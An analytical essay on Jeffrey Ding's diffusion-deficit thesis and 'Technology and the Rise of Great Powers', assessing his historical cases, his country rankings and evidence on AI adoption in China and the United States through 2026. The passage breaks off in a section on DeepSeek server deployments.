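# Jeffrey Ding's Diffusion-Deficit Thesis and "Technology and the Rise of Great Powers"

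## Ding's claim and the theory behind it

Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how new technologies change the balance of power between states. He is best known for arguing that, during a technological revolution, the great power that spreads the new technology most widely through its own economy pulls ahead of its rivals, even if they are more inventive and wherever the technology came from. Ding also argues that China has become very good at producing new technology but remains much worse at using it across its economy, so forecasts based on Chinese patents and research budgets overrate its chances of overtaking the United States.

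In an interview with The Wire China, a news magazine on China's economy, Ding split technological change into phases. Invention is the first breakthrough, innovation is its first practical application, and diffusion is the spread of that application through a population of users. Ding focuses on diffusion within a country, among its firms and institutions. A state's *innovation capacity* is its ability to introduce technologies that are new to the world, and its *diffusion capacity* is its ability to spread new technologies, foreign or home-grown, throughout its economy. A rising power that innovates well but spreads technology badly has a *diffusion deficit*, and Ding expects its rise to falter sooner than its innovation record would suggest. In a passage quoted by the newsletter ChinaTalk, he also allows for a *diffusion surplus*, in which a country innovates little but adopts technology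 widely. Observers who count inventions will underrate such a country.

Ding circulated the argument in a 2022 working paper. *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding 2024) applied it to China. Most people date that article to 2023, when the *Review of International Political Economy* put it online. Ding set out the general theory in a 2024 article in *International Studies Quarterly*, "The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership", and at full length in the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, published by Princeton University Press the same year.

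Countries that are good at inventing technology are usually good at adopting it too, as Ding acknowledges. In *China’s Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, his testimony to a US congressional commission on China, Ding (2023) noted that the country that pioneers a method has a head start in adopting it, and that outsiders struggle to copy a technique without the unwritten know-how of the people who developed it. But adoption also depends on trade openness, schooling and institutions that move technology from laboratories to firms. These can be strong where invention is weak, so latecomers sometimes adopt technology faster than pioneers.

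Ding cites two economic studies to support giving diffusion more weight. One attributes 93 percent of the growth in total factor productivity (the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain) in rich countries to knowledge that originated abroad. The other found that later productivity correlated more closely with measures of how widely information about new products and processes circulated than with research spending and patenting. The 93 percent figure shows that a country need not invent what it uses, but it gives Ding's theory only limited support because it concerns knowledge crossing borders, and his theory is about what happens after the knowledge arrives.

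### Two accounts of a technological rise

Ding wants to replace *leading-sector theory*, which holds that a few new, fast-growing industries power each era of growth, and that the state that dominates innovation in those industries becomes the most powerful. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary that a great power becomes the hegemon "through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". *Tomorrow's Electricity*, Wellisz's (2024) review of Ding's book for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, lists the usual candidates: steel, chemicals, motor vehicles, consumer electronics and semiconductors.

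Ding starts instead from *general-purpose technologies*, such as computing, which keep improving, find uses in many industries and prompt further inventions that their benefits depend on. Electricity is the standard example, and Ding explained to ChinaTalk why its benefits took so long to arrive. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, and replacing that engine with an electric one gained little. The gains came when owners rebuilt factories around machines that each had their own electric drive, which first required power stations, utilities and better turbines. Ding calls his account of how states benefit from such technologies "GPT diffusion theory", where "GPT" stands for "general-purpose technology" and does not refer to OpenAI's models.

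Ding's 2024 article contrasts the two theories on three points, and historical evidence could support one over the other on each.

The two explanations differ first in timing. If leading sectors drive a state's rise, the largest gains come early, while the industry is young and the pioneer has it nearly to itself. Gains from general-purpose technologies are small in the early decades. Ding told ChinaTalk that past revolutionary technologies often took four or five decades to have the effect people expected. Wellisz gives the example of the electrical generator, which dates from 1871, decades before American industry electrified on a large scale.

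The theories also disagree about the phase in which a state gains its lead. In leading-sector theory, a state gains it during innovation, by introducing the technology and keeping rivals out. Ding thinks that no state keeps a general-purpose technology to itself for long, and that the lead goes to whichever great power uses it most intensively after several have acquired it.

Ding also expects productivity growth to be broad, with small contributions from a great many industries, including unglamorous ones. If a country's rise were driven by leading sectors, a few prominent industries should account for most of its productivity growth.

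The two theories' lists of technologies overlap. Drezner names electricity among the leading sectors of the late nineteenth century, while Ding treats it as the model general-purpose technology. Classifying technologies therefore can't decide between the theories. The theories differ on how a given technology made a country richer, and testing that requires evidence on dates, adoption and productivity by industry.

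### From engineers to a power transition

Ding's causal chain begins with training. He uses *skill infrastructure* to mean the education, training and professional bodies that widen the pool of engineers able to apply a general-purpose technology. He told ChinaTalk that such technologies tend to bring new disciplines: mechanical engineering followed mechanisation, electrical engineering followed electrification, and computer science followed the computer. He focuses on average engineers, who adapt machines and programs designed by others to their own firm's business. Ding would have a state widen its talent pool, whereas under leading-sector theory it would deepen that pool with elite laboratories and a small number of brilliant specialists.

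When a country has enough such people and its universities and companies talk to each other, more industries adopt the technology and modify it to suit their needs. Those modifications prompt further inventions. Productivity across the economy then grows faster than in rival countries, and if this continues for decades, the country overtakes the old leader. This change in which state leads the world economy is called a *power transition*.

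Ding measures economic leadership by size and efficiency together. In a roundtable on the book, *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the international relations scholar David Kang objected to this measure. He pointed out that China has about four times the population of the United States, so it could match American output with a quarter of American output per head. Ding replied that a huge but inefficient economy has to spend much of what it produces on welfare and domestic security, which leaves less to project abroad. That is a reasonable ground for the measure, but it means that China could pass the United States in total output without a power transition in Ding's sense. His forecast therefore answers a somewhat different question from the one that concerns a reader who cares mainly about total output.

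In the ChinaTalk interview, Teddy Collins, formerly of DeepMind and the White House science office, asked Ding roughly why his theory starts with skills, when firms also need capital, new buildings and managers willing to change how they work. Ding agreed that reorganisation and vested interests affect the pace of adoption. He prefers factors that cut across industries, such as the general level of engineering talent, partly because the strength of vested interests is hard to measure and varies between industries. The theory's emphasis on skills therefore partly reflects what researchers can measure. Two of the roundtable's reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, raise a different concern about the role of skills: AI might be a special case, because it replaces workers quickly and could drive its own diffusion. If AI systems can do the adapting that average engineers used to do, a shortage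 of engineers holds a country back less. Ding does not address this in his reply.

Chemistry before the First World War illustrates the causal chain Ding proposes. Germany led in the science. Of the Nobel Prizes in chemistry from 1901 to 1930, more than ten went to Germans and one went to an American, Theodore Richards in 1914. In 1899 German publications drew about half of the citations in American chemistry journals, roughly double the share that went to American publications. German firms also dominated synthetic dyes, the high technology of the day. Anyone ranking countries by innovation capacity would have expected Germany to come out ahead.

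The Americans turned the running of chemical plants into a profession. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened a course in chemical engineering in 1888, when German companies generally paired research chemists with mechanical engineers and saw no need for a separate field. In 1915 the consultant Arthur D. Little gave the new discipline its organising idea, the "unit operation". Making dye and refining oil can both be broken down into a sequence of common steps such as distilling, filtering, crystallising and drying. Instead of learning separate recipes for thousands of products, a student could learn a short list of operations and use them in petroleum, paper, glass or food. This is what Ding means by skill infrastructure. As Wei and Solingen summarise the case, Germany had the star scientists, but the United States gained the advantage by scaling up basic chemical processes across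 many industries. By 1913 the United States made about a third of the world's chemicals and Germany about a quarter.

The chemical engineering example clearly shows that a country can trail badly in research and still lead in production. It does not show that chemical engineering produced the American lead of 1913, since Little coined his term two years later and the United States already had a far larger home market than Germany. Ding also doesn't rely on chemicals to explain how the United States overtook Britain in this period. He told ChinaTalk that the key was interchangeable manufacturing, the use of machine tools to make identical parts for sewing machines, bicycles and many other products. Chemical engineering is best read as an illustration of Ding's mechanism, and its largest benefits came after the war.

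### Where the theory stops

Ding is fairly careful to limit his thesis to technology's part in a country's rise. He told the think tank ECIPE (2025) that the book does not give an overall account of why Britain became a great power. In it, he examines how technology drove Britain's rise, if it did. The same limit applies to China. In *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), a restatement of his thesis for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, he wrote that China was far less likely to sustain its rise than innovation measures imply, and added in brackets that this held for technological advance as a source of growth. A country can also grow by moving farmers into cities or by having a young workforce, as China did for decades, though Ding thinks those sources are running down.

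The other limit concerns kinds of power that depend little on long-run growth. In his 2023 testimony, Ding said that a focus on innovation may be appropriate for judging prestige, control over global supply chains and military strength. He repeated the caveat to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2023) that September, this time about AI and national security. A state with a diffusion deficit might still control a component its rivals depend on, or field a new weapon before they do.

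This modesty is in some tension with Ding's reason for studying economic power, which is that states can convert it into nearly everything else. He described it to ChinaTalk as the most "fungible" form of power. The two positions are compatible over the long term, because a state with a richer and more efficient economy can buy the better army over forty years, though it may not have time to do so in five. The theory offers little guidance about what happens in between.

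### Can anyone apply it in advance?

In the roundtable, Drezner doubts that analysts can identify general-purpose technologies before the outcome is known. Historians can see that electricity was one. But if analysts can't identify such technologies in advance, he argues, the contrast with leading sectors is "a distinction without a difference" and the theory is purely retrospective. If green technology ends up in wider use than AI, a country that built its institutions around AI will probably have built the wrong ones.

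Ding replies that forecasts don't have to be perfect to be useful, and points to Sergio Petralia, who scores technologies using patent records. For each technology, Petralia collects the patents that use related vocabulary and counts how many technological classes they fall into. A technology that appears in patents for engines, textiles and medical devices therefore scores higher than one confined to a single class.

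This partly answers the strongest version of Drezner's objection, because the score is available while a technology is still spreading, long before the effects show up in national productivity. Somebody still has to decide how high a score is high enough, and very early calls are impossible because there must already be a body of patents to count. The score also measures breadth of invention, not breadth of use. Ding himself objects to the usual rankings because patents are weak evidence of whether ordinary firms adopt a technology, so he can use a patent count to identify technologies capable of spreading widely, but not to show that they will. The difficulty is smaller for AI, which already has uses in many industries, than for a technology just out of the laboratory.

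Wei and Solingen want Ding to specify in advance which arrangements make skill infrastructure effective, "rather than asserting success because diffusion happened". The argument becomes circular if a country counts as having good skill infrastructure because it adopted a technology widely, since skill infrastructure then cannot explain the adoption.

Ding concedes that he does not specify the precise arrangements. He says their form changes with the period, but their function is always to broaden and systematise the engineering knowledge that a particular technology requires. In Britain's industrial revolution, mechanics' institutes held lectures at night, and in the computer age, universities created degrees in computer science.

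This works as a definition, and it explains why a checklist drawn from one century would mislead in the next, but it only half answers the charge of circularity. "Whatever broadens the relevant skills" is not circular if a researcher measures the skills separately before looking at adoption or growth, for instance by counting the institutions that train engineers. Ding does this for AI when he compares the number of American and Chinese universities that meet a minimum standard of AI research. He cannot yet tell a government which reform will raise that number. His one suggestion, that decentralised education systems may respond faster to new demands for skills, is a hypothesis he offers for others to investigate.

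## The evidence from industrial history and country rankings

Ding tests his theory on three contests for economic leadership, one from each industrial revolution: Britain's rise, the American overtaking of Britain before the First World War, and Japan's challenge to the United States in the late twentieth century. He works out what leading-sector theory and his own theory predict, then looks at when productivity rose and which industries contributed. He first made this comparison in his Oxford doctoral thesis (Ding 2021). Kang notes in the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues that the book also checks two other explanations: that foreign threats push states to adopt technology, and that some varieties of capitalism suit it better than others. A fourth case, the Soviet Union, comes from Ding's article on the diffusion deficit and illustrates how badly a count of inventions can mislead.

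### Britain and the United States

Cotton is the textbook example of a leading sector. The industry was new and grew very fast, and British mills dominated it. If cotton explains Britain's rise, the big gains should have come early and mostly from textiles. Ding argues, in the historian Victor Seow's roundtable summary of the book, that Britain led because mechanisation spread through many industries, not because the country dominated one. If he is right, the gains should have started slowly and then appeared in many trades.

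The dates of Britain's industrial rise fit Ding's argument. The spinning jenny, the water frame and James Watt's improved steam engine all date from the 1760s and 1770s, but in *Research*, the list of publications on his website, Ding places Britain's rise to preeminence in the early nineteenth century. According to Drezner's summary of the book, machines spread so well in Britain because trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs.

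Britain is still a weak test because it led in both inventing and using machines, so both theories correctly predict its rise. The cotton mills were also large buyers of iron machinery, so separating the growth of cotton from the spread of mechanisation means dividing up gains that came from the same machines.

The American case separates the theories better because the most inventive country did not take the economic lead. Germany had a leading chemical industry and strong scientific and technical education, but, as Seow notes, these did not give it the lead in productivity across the economy. The United States took that lead, which Ding attributes to machine tools and interchangeable parts. Machine tools are the lathes, milling machines and grinders that cut metal to shape. Cutting a part to an exact size is much the same job for a rifle, a sewing machine or a bicycle, so a toolmaker who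 solved a problem for one industry could sell the solution to the next. A general-purpose technology is supposed to spread across industries in this way. Electricity is a more famous explanation for the American lead, but it arrived too late, because American factories mostly electrified after the United States had passed Britain.

Ding's own summary of the book says that both America and Germany overtook Britain in this period, which gives leading-sector theory some support. The theory explains reasonably well how Germany passed Britain on the strength of its new industries, but it has difficulty explaining why the United States finished ahead of both.

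### Japan

In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics and other new industries, so leading-sector theory predicts that it would have overtaken the United States. Under Ding's theory, the advantage went to the country that spread computers most widely, which was the United States. That advantage took a long time to appear. The economist Robert Solow complained in 1987 that the computer age showed up everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the American productivity boom arrived only in the 1990s. According to Seow's summary of the book, computers never changed Japan's service industries deeply enough to raise productivity at scale. This matters because most people in a rich country work in services, and excellent electronics factories do little to make a bank or a shop more efficient.

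Wei and Solingen consider this case strong support for Ding because Japan pioneered new technology without spreading it widely, so the two theories predict different outcomes.

Kang thinks there are simpler explanations for Japan's failure to match the United States. Japan had 130 million people in the 1990s and the United States, by his figure, had 350 million, so Japan would have needed three times the American output per head. He also blames a political system that put off reform. Japan's economy grew from $4.7 trillion in 1990 to $6.2 trillion in 2019 in constant dollars, or 0.97 percent a year. At 3 percent a year it would have reached about $11 trillion. Kang considers that lost growth more important than any difference in the diffusion of technology.

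Kang's figure for the American population is too high, since the 1990 census counted about 249 million people. Ding describes Japan's population as about half that of the United States. He replies that Japan's challenge was real. In the first half of the 1990s, Japan's GDP per head peaked at around 85 percent of the American level, and its total GDP reached 71 percent.

A country with half the people of the United States and 85 percent of its output per head would produce a little over 40 percent of its output, not 71 percent. The 71 percent must come from market exchange rates, at a time when the yen was extremely strong, and the 85 percent from a measure that adjusts for Japan's high prices. On the adjusted measure, Japan's economy was never close to the size of the American economy, so Kang's objection is stronger than Ding acknowledges in his reply. Ding's remark that China, at around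 65 percent of American GDP, has further to go than Japan did at its peak also relies on market exchange rates. Adjusted for prices, China's economy is already larger than America's.

If Japan was too small to overtake the United States whatever it did, its failure to do so counts against neither theory. Ding can still point to productivity, since a small population doesn't explain why output per worker stopped catching up. Stalled reform might explain it, but its effects are hard to separate from those of slow diffusion, because a service firm protected from competition has little reason to reorganise itself around computers.

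### The Soviet Union

In the 1950s and 1960s many scholars and officials greatly overestimated the Soviet Union's technological strength. It had launched the first satellite, and American policymakers worried that it was producing about twice as many science doctorates as the United States. By 1970 it led the world in research spending as a share of national output. But its productivity growth slowed, and the overestimate became clear by the 1970s.

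Ding's essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute argues that measures of adoption would have shown early signs of Soviet technological weakness. One comparison of countries across nine areas of technology ranked the Soviet Union first at pioneering innovations and last at adopting them throughout the economy. The Central Intelligence Agency concluded in 1969 that the average technology in use did not match that of the United States or Western Europe in any major Soviet industry.

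For example, Soviet engineers were among the pioneers of continuous casting in steelmaking, but Soviet mills took it up much more slowly than Japanese ones. In continuous casting, a mill pours molten metal into a mould that turns out one long solid strand, instead of casting separate ingots that it must later reheat and roll. The method saves energy and wastes less metal.

The Soviet Union is the clearest case of a diffusion deficit in Ding's evidence, and contemporaries could have seen it, as the CIA did. But it may not tell us much about China. Soviet factory managers had to meet output targets, and stopping production to install new equipment put those targets at risk. Most Chinese firms have competitors that will take their customers if they fall behind. Ding does see a similarity, though the problem he describes in China is much milder. In an interview with Johanna Costigan for the online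 magazine ChinaFile, he said that vestiges of central planning remain in Chinese science, where the government stands between universities and companies and slows exchange between them.

### From a few cases to many countries

Ding studies only three contests, but there have been only three industrial revolutions, so he did not pick his cases from a long list. He also selects great powers by a rule, and all of them, including Japan, ranked in the top six on a measure that combines economic size with efficiency. He had more discretion in choosing the decisive technologies, where he picked mechanisation over cotton, machine tools over electricity, and computers over consumer electronics. Each choice is defensible given the dates, but he made them all knowing which countries had won.

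Cases like these can refute a strong claim. If dominating new industries were enough to make a country the economic leader, Germany and Japan should have done better than they did. But three cases are too few to determine how much of the American or British success came from training engineers, because the winners also differed from the losers in natural resources, market size and politics.

In the book's sixth chapter, Ding tries to get around this with statistics. He looks beyond the great powers to a wider set of countries and tests whether those with better skill infrastructure in software engineering adopted computers more fully. Wei and Solingen see the case studies as evidence that the theory holds within the cases, and this chapter as a check on how far it generalises. Drezner, who is otherwise critical of the book, counts its quantitative evidence in the thesis's favour. The design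 also avoids the circularity that Wei and Solingen warn of.

But it tests only the first step in his argument. A country could train programmers, fill its offices with computers, see little growth, and still count as a success on this test. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because firms that buy computers want programmers, and universities respond by opening computing courses. Researchers can adjust for rich countries having more computing courses and more computers, but that does not show which came first.

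### Scoring China

China's own record is awkward for the thesis. Kang points out that Ding's book attributes 78 percent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 to total factor productivity. The figure contradicts sceptics who used to say that East Asian growth came from adding workers and machines. Kang takes it as a sign that China may be more likely to catch up than other countries were, though he isn't sure whether it helps or hurts Ding's theory.

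China's productivity growth over the three decades to 2007 probably weakens Ding's thesis a little. Total factor productivity includes gains from letting farmers move to factories and from scrapping bad planning. But a poor country also raises its productivity by adopting methods that already exist elsewhere, which is what Ding means by diffusion, and a country that was bad at this should have struggled to keep it up for that long. Ding's best answer is that the period ended in 2007 and productivity growth has slowed since. Output per worker has still risen quickly, though. The *Global Innovation Index 2024*, from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, puts the increase at 6.6 percent a year from 2013 to 2023, and 4.4 percent in the last year of that decade. Some of that increase comes from firms buying more equipment, so it doesn't show how well they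 use it.

Ding's evidence for a deficit today starts from the 2020 edition of the same index, which ranks countries by combining dozens of indicators into one score. In his testimony to the congressional commission on China, Ding sorted the indicators into two groups. He counted the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms as innovation, and links between businesses and universities as diffusion. He then averaged each country's world ranks within each group, so a lower number is better.

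| | Average rank, innovation | Average rank, diffusion | Places worse on diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |
| China's distance behind | 1.9 | 20.3 | 18.4 |

China and the United States rank nearly level on innovation, but China ranks 20 places lower on diffusion. This result goes against rankings such as one by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute that had China leading in 37 of 44 technologies. But the United States also ranks 15 places lower on diffusion than on innovation, so the method, taken literally, implies that Ding's example of a successful diffuser has a sizeable diffusion deficit too.

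The likely reason is China's size. A country of 1.4 billion people has many universities and firms, so its best three of each will tend to be very good, and an indicator based on the top three favours any large country. Measures of how widely firms or people use something usually average over the whole country, which favours small, rich and uniform places such as Singapore or Denmark. Sorting the indicators into "innovation" and "diffusion" therefore partly sorts them by whether they favour large countries. China would show a gap on such a test even if its firms adopted technology about as well as one could expect.

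The choice between proportional and absolute measures can change which country ranks higher. ITIF (2023), a Washington think tank that studies technology policy, compared Chinese and American capabilities in innovation and advanced industry. It put China in 2020 at about 75 percent of the American level when adjusted for country size and 139 percent in absolute terms. Proportional measures suit Ding's purpose because he cares about efficiency, but they hide regional differences in a country as uneven as China. A coastal region with more people than Japan could use technology intensively while the interior lowers the national average.

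Income is a second confounder. China is much poorer per head than the United States, and poorer countries have less of nearly everything that costs money. In WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2023* (2023), China scored above the average for upper-middle-income countries in all seven areas the index covers. Ding needs to show that China spreads technology badly, but a 20-place gap with the United States is also consistent with China spreading it about as well as a middle-income country can.

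Averaging ranks also adds noise. A rank shows who is ahead but not by how much, so where scores are close together, a trivial difference can move a country ten places. One very poor rank can outweigh several good ones. For example, ranks of 5, 5 and 120 average about 43, which is far from all three.

Ding also sorted the indicators himself. Links between businesses and universities help firms invent new methods as well as adopt existing ones, so another researcher could reasonably put that indicator under innovation or leave it out. A fairer test would have several people sort the indicators without seeing the ranks, and then check whether the gap remains.

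That indicator is also a matter of opinion, since the index has taken it from a World Economic Forum survey that asks executives how far businesses and universities in their country work together. The Forum's Global Competitiveness Index uses the same survey. *Pillar 12*, an Azerbaijani guide to that index from azranking.az, shows that its scores for workforce diversity and business clusters are executives' answers to survey questions, with diversity rated from 1 to 7. An executive in Shenzhen and one in Boston may have quite different ideas of what a 5 means. Most of the innovation index relies on firmer data. Of the 80 indicators in the 2023 edition, WIPO classes 64 as hard data and 11 as composites, leaving only five others. The survey problem is serious only if those five account for much of the weight in Ding's diffusion group.

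Later editions of the index do not contradict this picture, but they are a poor substitute for repeating Ding's exercise. In 2023 China ranked 6th for knowledge and technology outputs, 22nd for human capital and research, 27th for infrastructure and 43rd for institutions. It did better on what its laboratories and high-technology firms produce than on the conditions around them. However, these categories do not match Ding's two groups, so the rankings cannot show whether the diffusion deficit has changed. Even an exact repeat of the exercise would be slow to reflect recent changes, because the 2023 edition allows data from as far back as 2013 where nothing newer exists.

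Ding's other ranking is even older. The International Telecommunication Union, another United Nations agency, publishes an index of access to and use of information technology. China ranked 83rd on it, 67 places behind the United States. The figure comes from a 2017 report, and Ding was still citing it in September 2024. He admitted to Costigan that good numbers on diffusion are much harder to find than patent counts or research budgets. That is a fair reason to use old data, but Chinese computing can change a lot in seven years.

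### Counting AI engineers

For AI, Ding measures skill infrastructure directly by estimating how many universities can train an average AI engineer. He counts a university if it employs at least one researcher who has published at least one paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020 and 2021, 159 American universities and 29 Chinese ones met this standard. He prefers this measure to counting computer science graduates because China has an enormous number of them, but the quality of their training varies.

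The idea is sensible, but the number is shaky. It comes from CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments by their publications and relies on contributors to supply the lists of staff. A university that nobody has entered is not counted, however much its researchers publish. One paper by one researcher is enough for a university to qualify, so 29 looks very low for a country with as many research universities as China, and some of the gap may be due to missing Chinese departments. Conference papers are also an odd measure of how well a university trains ordinary engineers.

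The count is also dated. China's education ministry approved an undergraduate major in AI in 2018, and universities around the country quickly adopted it. A student who enrolled that autumn would normally have graduated in 2022, after Ding's data end. Ding acknowledged in 2023 that it was too early to judge these reforms, but he used the same count again in 2024.

Two other figures in his testimony avoid the CSRankings problem. From 2015 to 2019, American researchers published more than twice as many AI papers co-written by company and university authors as Chinese researchers did. This supports his claim that American universities and firms are in closer contact, at least on research. The second figure is China's public spending on education, which in 2018 was a smaller share of its economy than in Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico or South Africa, even though China spent a far larger share on research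 than any of them. This is more relevant than the list of universities to a theory about average engineers rather than star scientists, and it fits the diagnosis that China's government has put invention first.

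## AI adoption in China and the United States since 2023

In his February 2023 testimony, Ding said that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt cloud computing, industrial robots, smart sensors and industrial software. He allowed exceptions such as high-speed rail and mobile payments. He later applied the argument to AI in the essay *China's AI Implementation Gap*. Chinese labs released more than 100 large language models in the first half of 2023, but many industrial companies did not really use them. General models did poorly on specialised work, adapting them was expensive, and buyers had no good way to compare them. Ding added that the problem was not unique to China. In an April 2024 survey, only 7 percent of Americans said they used ChatGPT every day.

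Much of Ding's evidence was already old. The reports behind the claims about sensors and software date from 2019 and 2020, so they are of little use for judging 2026. The comparison for cloud computing, in which firms rent computing power from a data centre, is from 2018, when more than 85 percent of American firms had adopted it, more than double the Chinese rate. Cloud computing matters because it is the easiest way for an ordinary firm to access AI. Ding blamed the Chinese lag partly on data and censorship rules that cut small businesses off from foreign services, and partly on state-owned companies that did not want to store their data elsewhere.

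Robot adoption is easier to check than AI adoption. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, more than half the world total, and about 34,000 in the United States. China has roughly eight times as many manufacturing workers, so the two countries are adding robots at about the same rate per worker. The federation's widely quoted figures for 2023 are 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in China and 295 in the United States. But the Chinese figure implies a manufacturing workforce of under 40 million, while China's economic census counts more than 100 million. Using the census count, China's density falls below 200. China therefore still trails in robots per worker, but Ding's description of its businesses as slow to adopt them is out of date.

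China's 2017 ranking of 83rd can't be compared directly with later ones, because the International Telecommunication Union suspended the index after that year and later relaunched it with a different method. Internet access has certainly improved. According to *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), a survey report by the state-run China Internet Network Information Center, 69.5 percent of rural people were online at the end of 2025, 37 percentage points more than a decade earlier.

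Two of the obstacles in Ding's essay, a shortage of AI workers and regulation, concern AI directly. He cited a government estimate that China was short of 5 million AI workers, and CNNIC still gives a shortage of more than 5 million, with one candidate for every ten jobs. But a shortage can come from fast-growing demand as well as from weak training, and 38.1 percent of Chinese students in higher education now take a degree or some courses related to AI. Regulation has eased. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, writes in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that the internet regulator more or less blocked the wide release of language models for the first eight months of 2023. By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed the regulator's filing process, 446 of them that year.

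### How many people use AI

The newsletter China Innovation Watch concluded in *China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (2026) that China was behind the United States in generative AI adoption, at 42.8 percent compared with 54.6 percent, but the two figures measure different things.

The Chinese figure, from CNNIC, is the share of the whole population, including small children and the very old, who had used a generative AI product in the six months to December 2025. The American figure, from *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025), is based on a survey of adults aged 18 to 64. The survey covers use of generative AI both at work and outside it.

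CNNIC's breakdown by age allows a rough correction. People aged 20 to 59 made up 68.5 percent of China's 602 million users, or about 412 million. China has around 790 million people of that age, so their adoption rate was about 52 percent. The quarterly American series, Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, stood at 55.9 percent in the last quarter of 2025. The correction narrows the gap from twelve points to about four. The difference in wording probably makes the gap look smaller than it is, since someone who tried a chatbot once in August counts as a user in China but might well tell an American surveyor that they don't use AI.

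China is also catching up quickly. The adoption rate reported by CNNIC was 17.7 percent in December 2024. By June 2026 it had passed 50 percent, with more than 700 million users, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). The American rate rose from 46.3 to 61.8 percent over roughly the same eighteen months. China's rapid growth fits poorly with the view that it is slow to spread technology, although chatbots are a consumer product, and Ding has always said that China does well with some consumer products.

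Microsoft's estimate for China is far lower, with 16.3 percent of people using generative AI in 2025, as The Wire China (2026) reported. Microsoft collects usage data through its own products and adjusts for use that those products don't capture. This method is poorly suited to China, where 86 percent of users reach AI through an app, usually a domestic one. Microsoft's American figure for the second half of 2025, 28.3 percent, is also only about half the survey's figure. But even if Microsoft undercounts both countries equally, its estimates put China further behind than the surveys do. China probably still trails the United States, by an uncertain amount.

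The Wire China gives other reasons for caution about user counts. It is hard to count the people who use an open model that someone else has downloaded and adapted. The counts can also overstate adoption, because companies build AI into apps that people already have, so some "users" never went looking for it. Alibaba and Tencent also spent heavily on giveaways at the 2026 lunar new year to get people to try their assistants, and one Alibaba promotion overwhelmed bubble tea shops with orders.

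Much of the Chinese use is light. In December 2025, people spent an average of 143 minutes in dedicated AI apps and under six minutes with the assistants built into their phones. Students made up 30.1 percent of users and factory workers 1.3 percent, or about 8 million people. Factories may still use AI that these figures miss, since a camera that checks welds has no "user" in CNNIC's sense. The total of 700 million users is therefore weak evidence about AI use in Chinese industry.

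More is known about use at work in the United States. The share of American workers who use generative AI in their jobs rose from 33 percent in August 2024 to 45 percent in May 2026, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* In a working paper with the same title, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that in 80 percent of occupations, at least one in five workers used it. Ding expects this kind of breadth from a general-purpose technology.

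### Firms that use AI and firms that have changed

The main source on AI use by American firms is a Census Bureau survey conducted every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7 percent of firms said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10 percent did. Tabarrok (2026) explains in *AI and Employment* that the bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, and the measured rate jumped to about 18 percent. By early October 2026 it was 24.6 percent, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart page from the American consultancy Kent Applied. Willison (2026) charts the same survey in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* and shows higher use among large firms, with 40.7 percent for those with at least 250 employees compared with 23.8 percent for those with 20 to 49.

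The best-known Chinese figure is much more dramatic. CNNIC reports that the share of industrial firms using large models and agents rose from 9.6 percent in 2024 to 47.5 percent in 2025. CNNIC took the number from China's economic planning agency, which took it from the market research firm IDC. China Innovation Watch concedes that a fivefold rise in a year "warrants scrutiny" but concludes that Chinese industry is moving from trials to production faster than firms elsewhere.

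A later official figure makes the 47.5 percent hard to believe for Chinese industry in general. According to People's Daily's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026), just over 30 percent of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million) used AI by June 2026. That figure excludes China's smallest manufacturers, and it covers AI of every kind, while IDC counted only large models and agents. These narrower technologies can't have been more common among the same firms a year earlier, unless many of the firms gave them up. IDC probably surveyed firms that were bigger or more advanced than average.

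If the lower figure is right, larger Chinese manufacturers use AI about as much as American firms with 50 to 250 employees, whose census rates range from 28 to 34 percent. The comparison is rough because the American figures cover every industry and count only use in the previous two weeks. Still, it suggests neither the large deficit that Ding described in 2023 nor a Chinese lead.

AI has not yet changed production much in either country. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week and expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. In the Census Bureau's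 survey, 95.7 percent of firms said that AI had not changed how many people they employed.

Chinese evidence of adoption at this depth comes mostly from showcase factories. CNNIC reports that AI has reached more than 70 percent of business activities in the country's "pilot factories", which the government selects for being advanced. These factories can show other firms what is possible, but they are not evidence about the average firm, and CNNIC doesn't estimate how AI affected their output or costs. A lack of visible gains this early is consistent with Ding's theory, but it leaves the theory's main forecast, about which country's productivity will benefit, untested for AI.

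### The DeepSeek machines

Ding's best evidence on AI adoption concerns the use of DeepSeek in China. After the Chinese company released a cheap and capable open model in January 2025, hospitals, local governments and state-owned companies announced that they were using it. One Chinese think tank counted 72 provincial and city governments that had "fully deployed" DeepSeek by early March. Ding translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter, ChinAI, and in the mid-2025 issue *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow* he asked how they had done this.

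Many organisations had bought an "all-in-one machine", a server with the model already installed. This appealed to those that wanted to keep their data on site. It also suited the market, where many customers, after years of software piracy, would rather pay for hardware than for a subscription.

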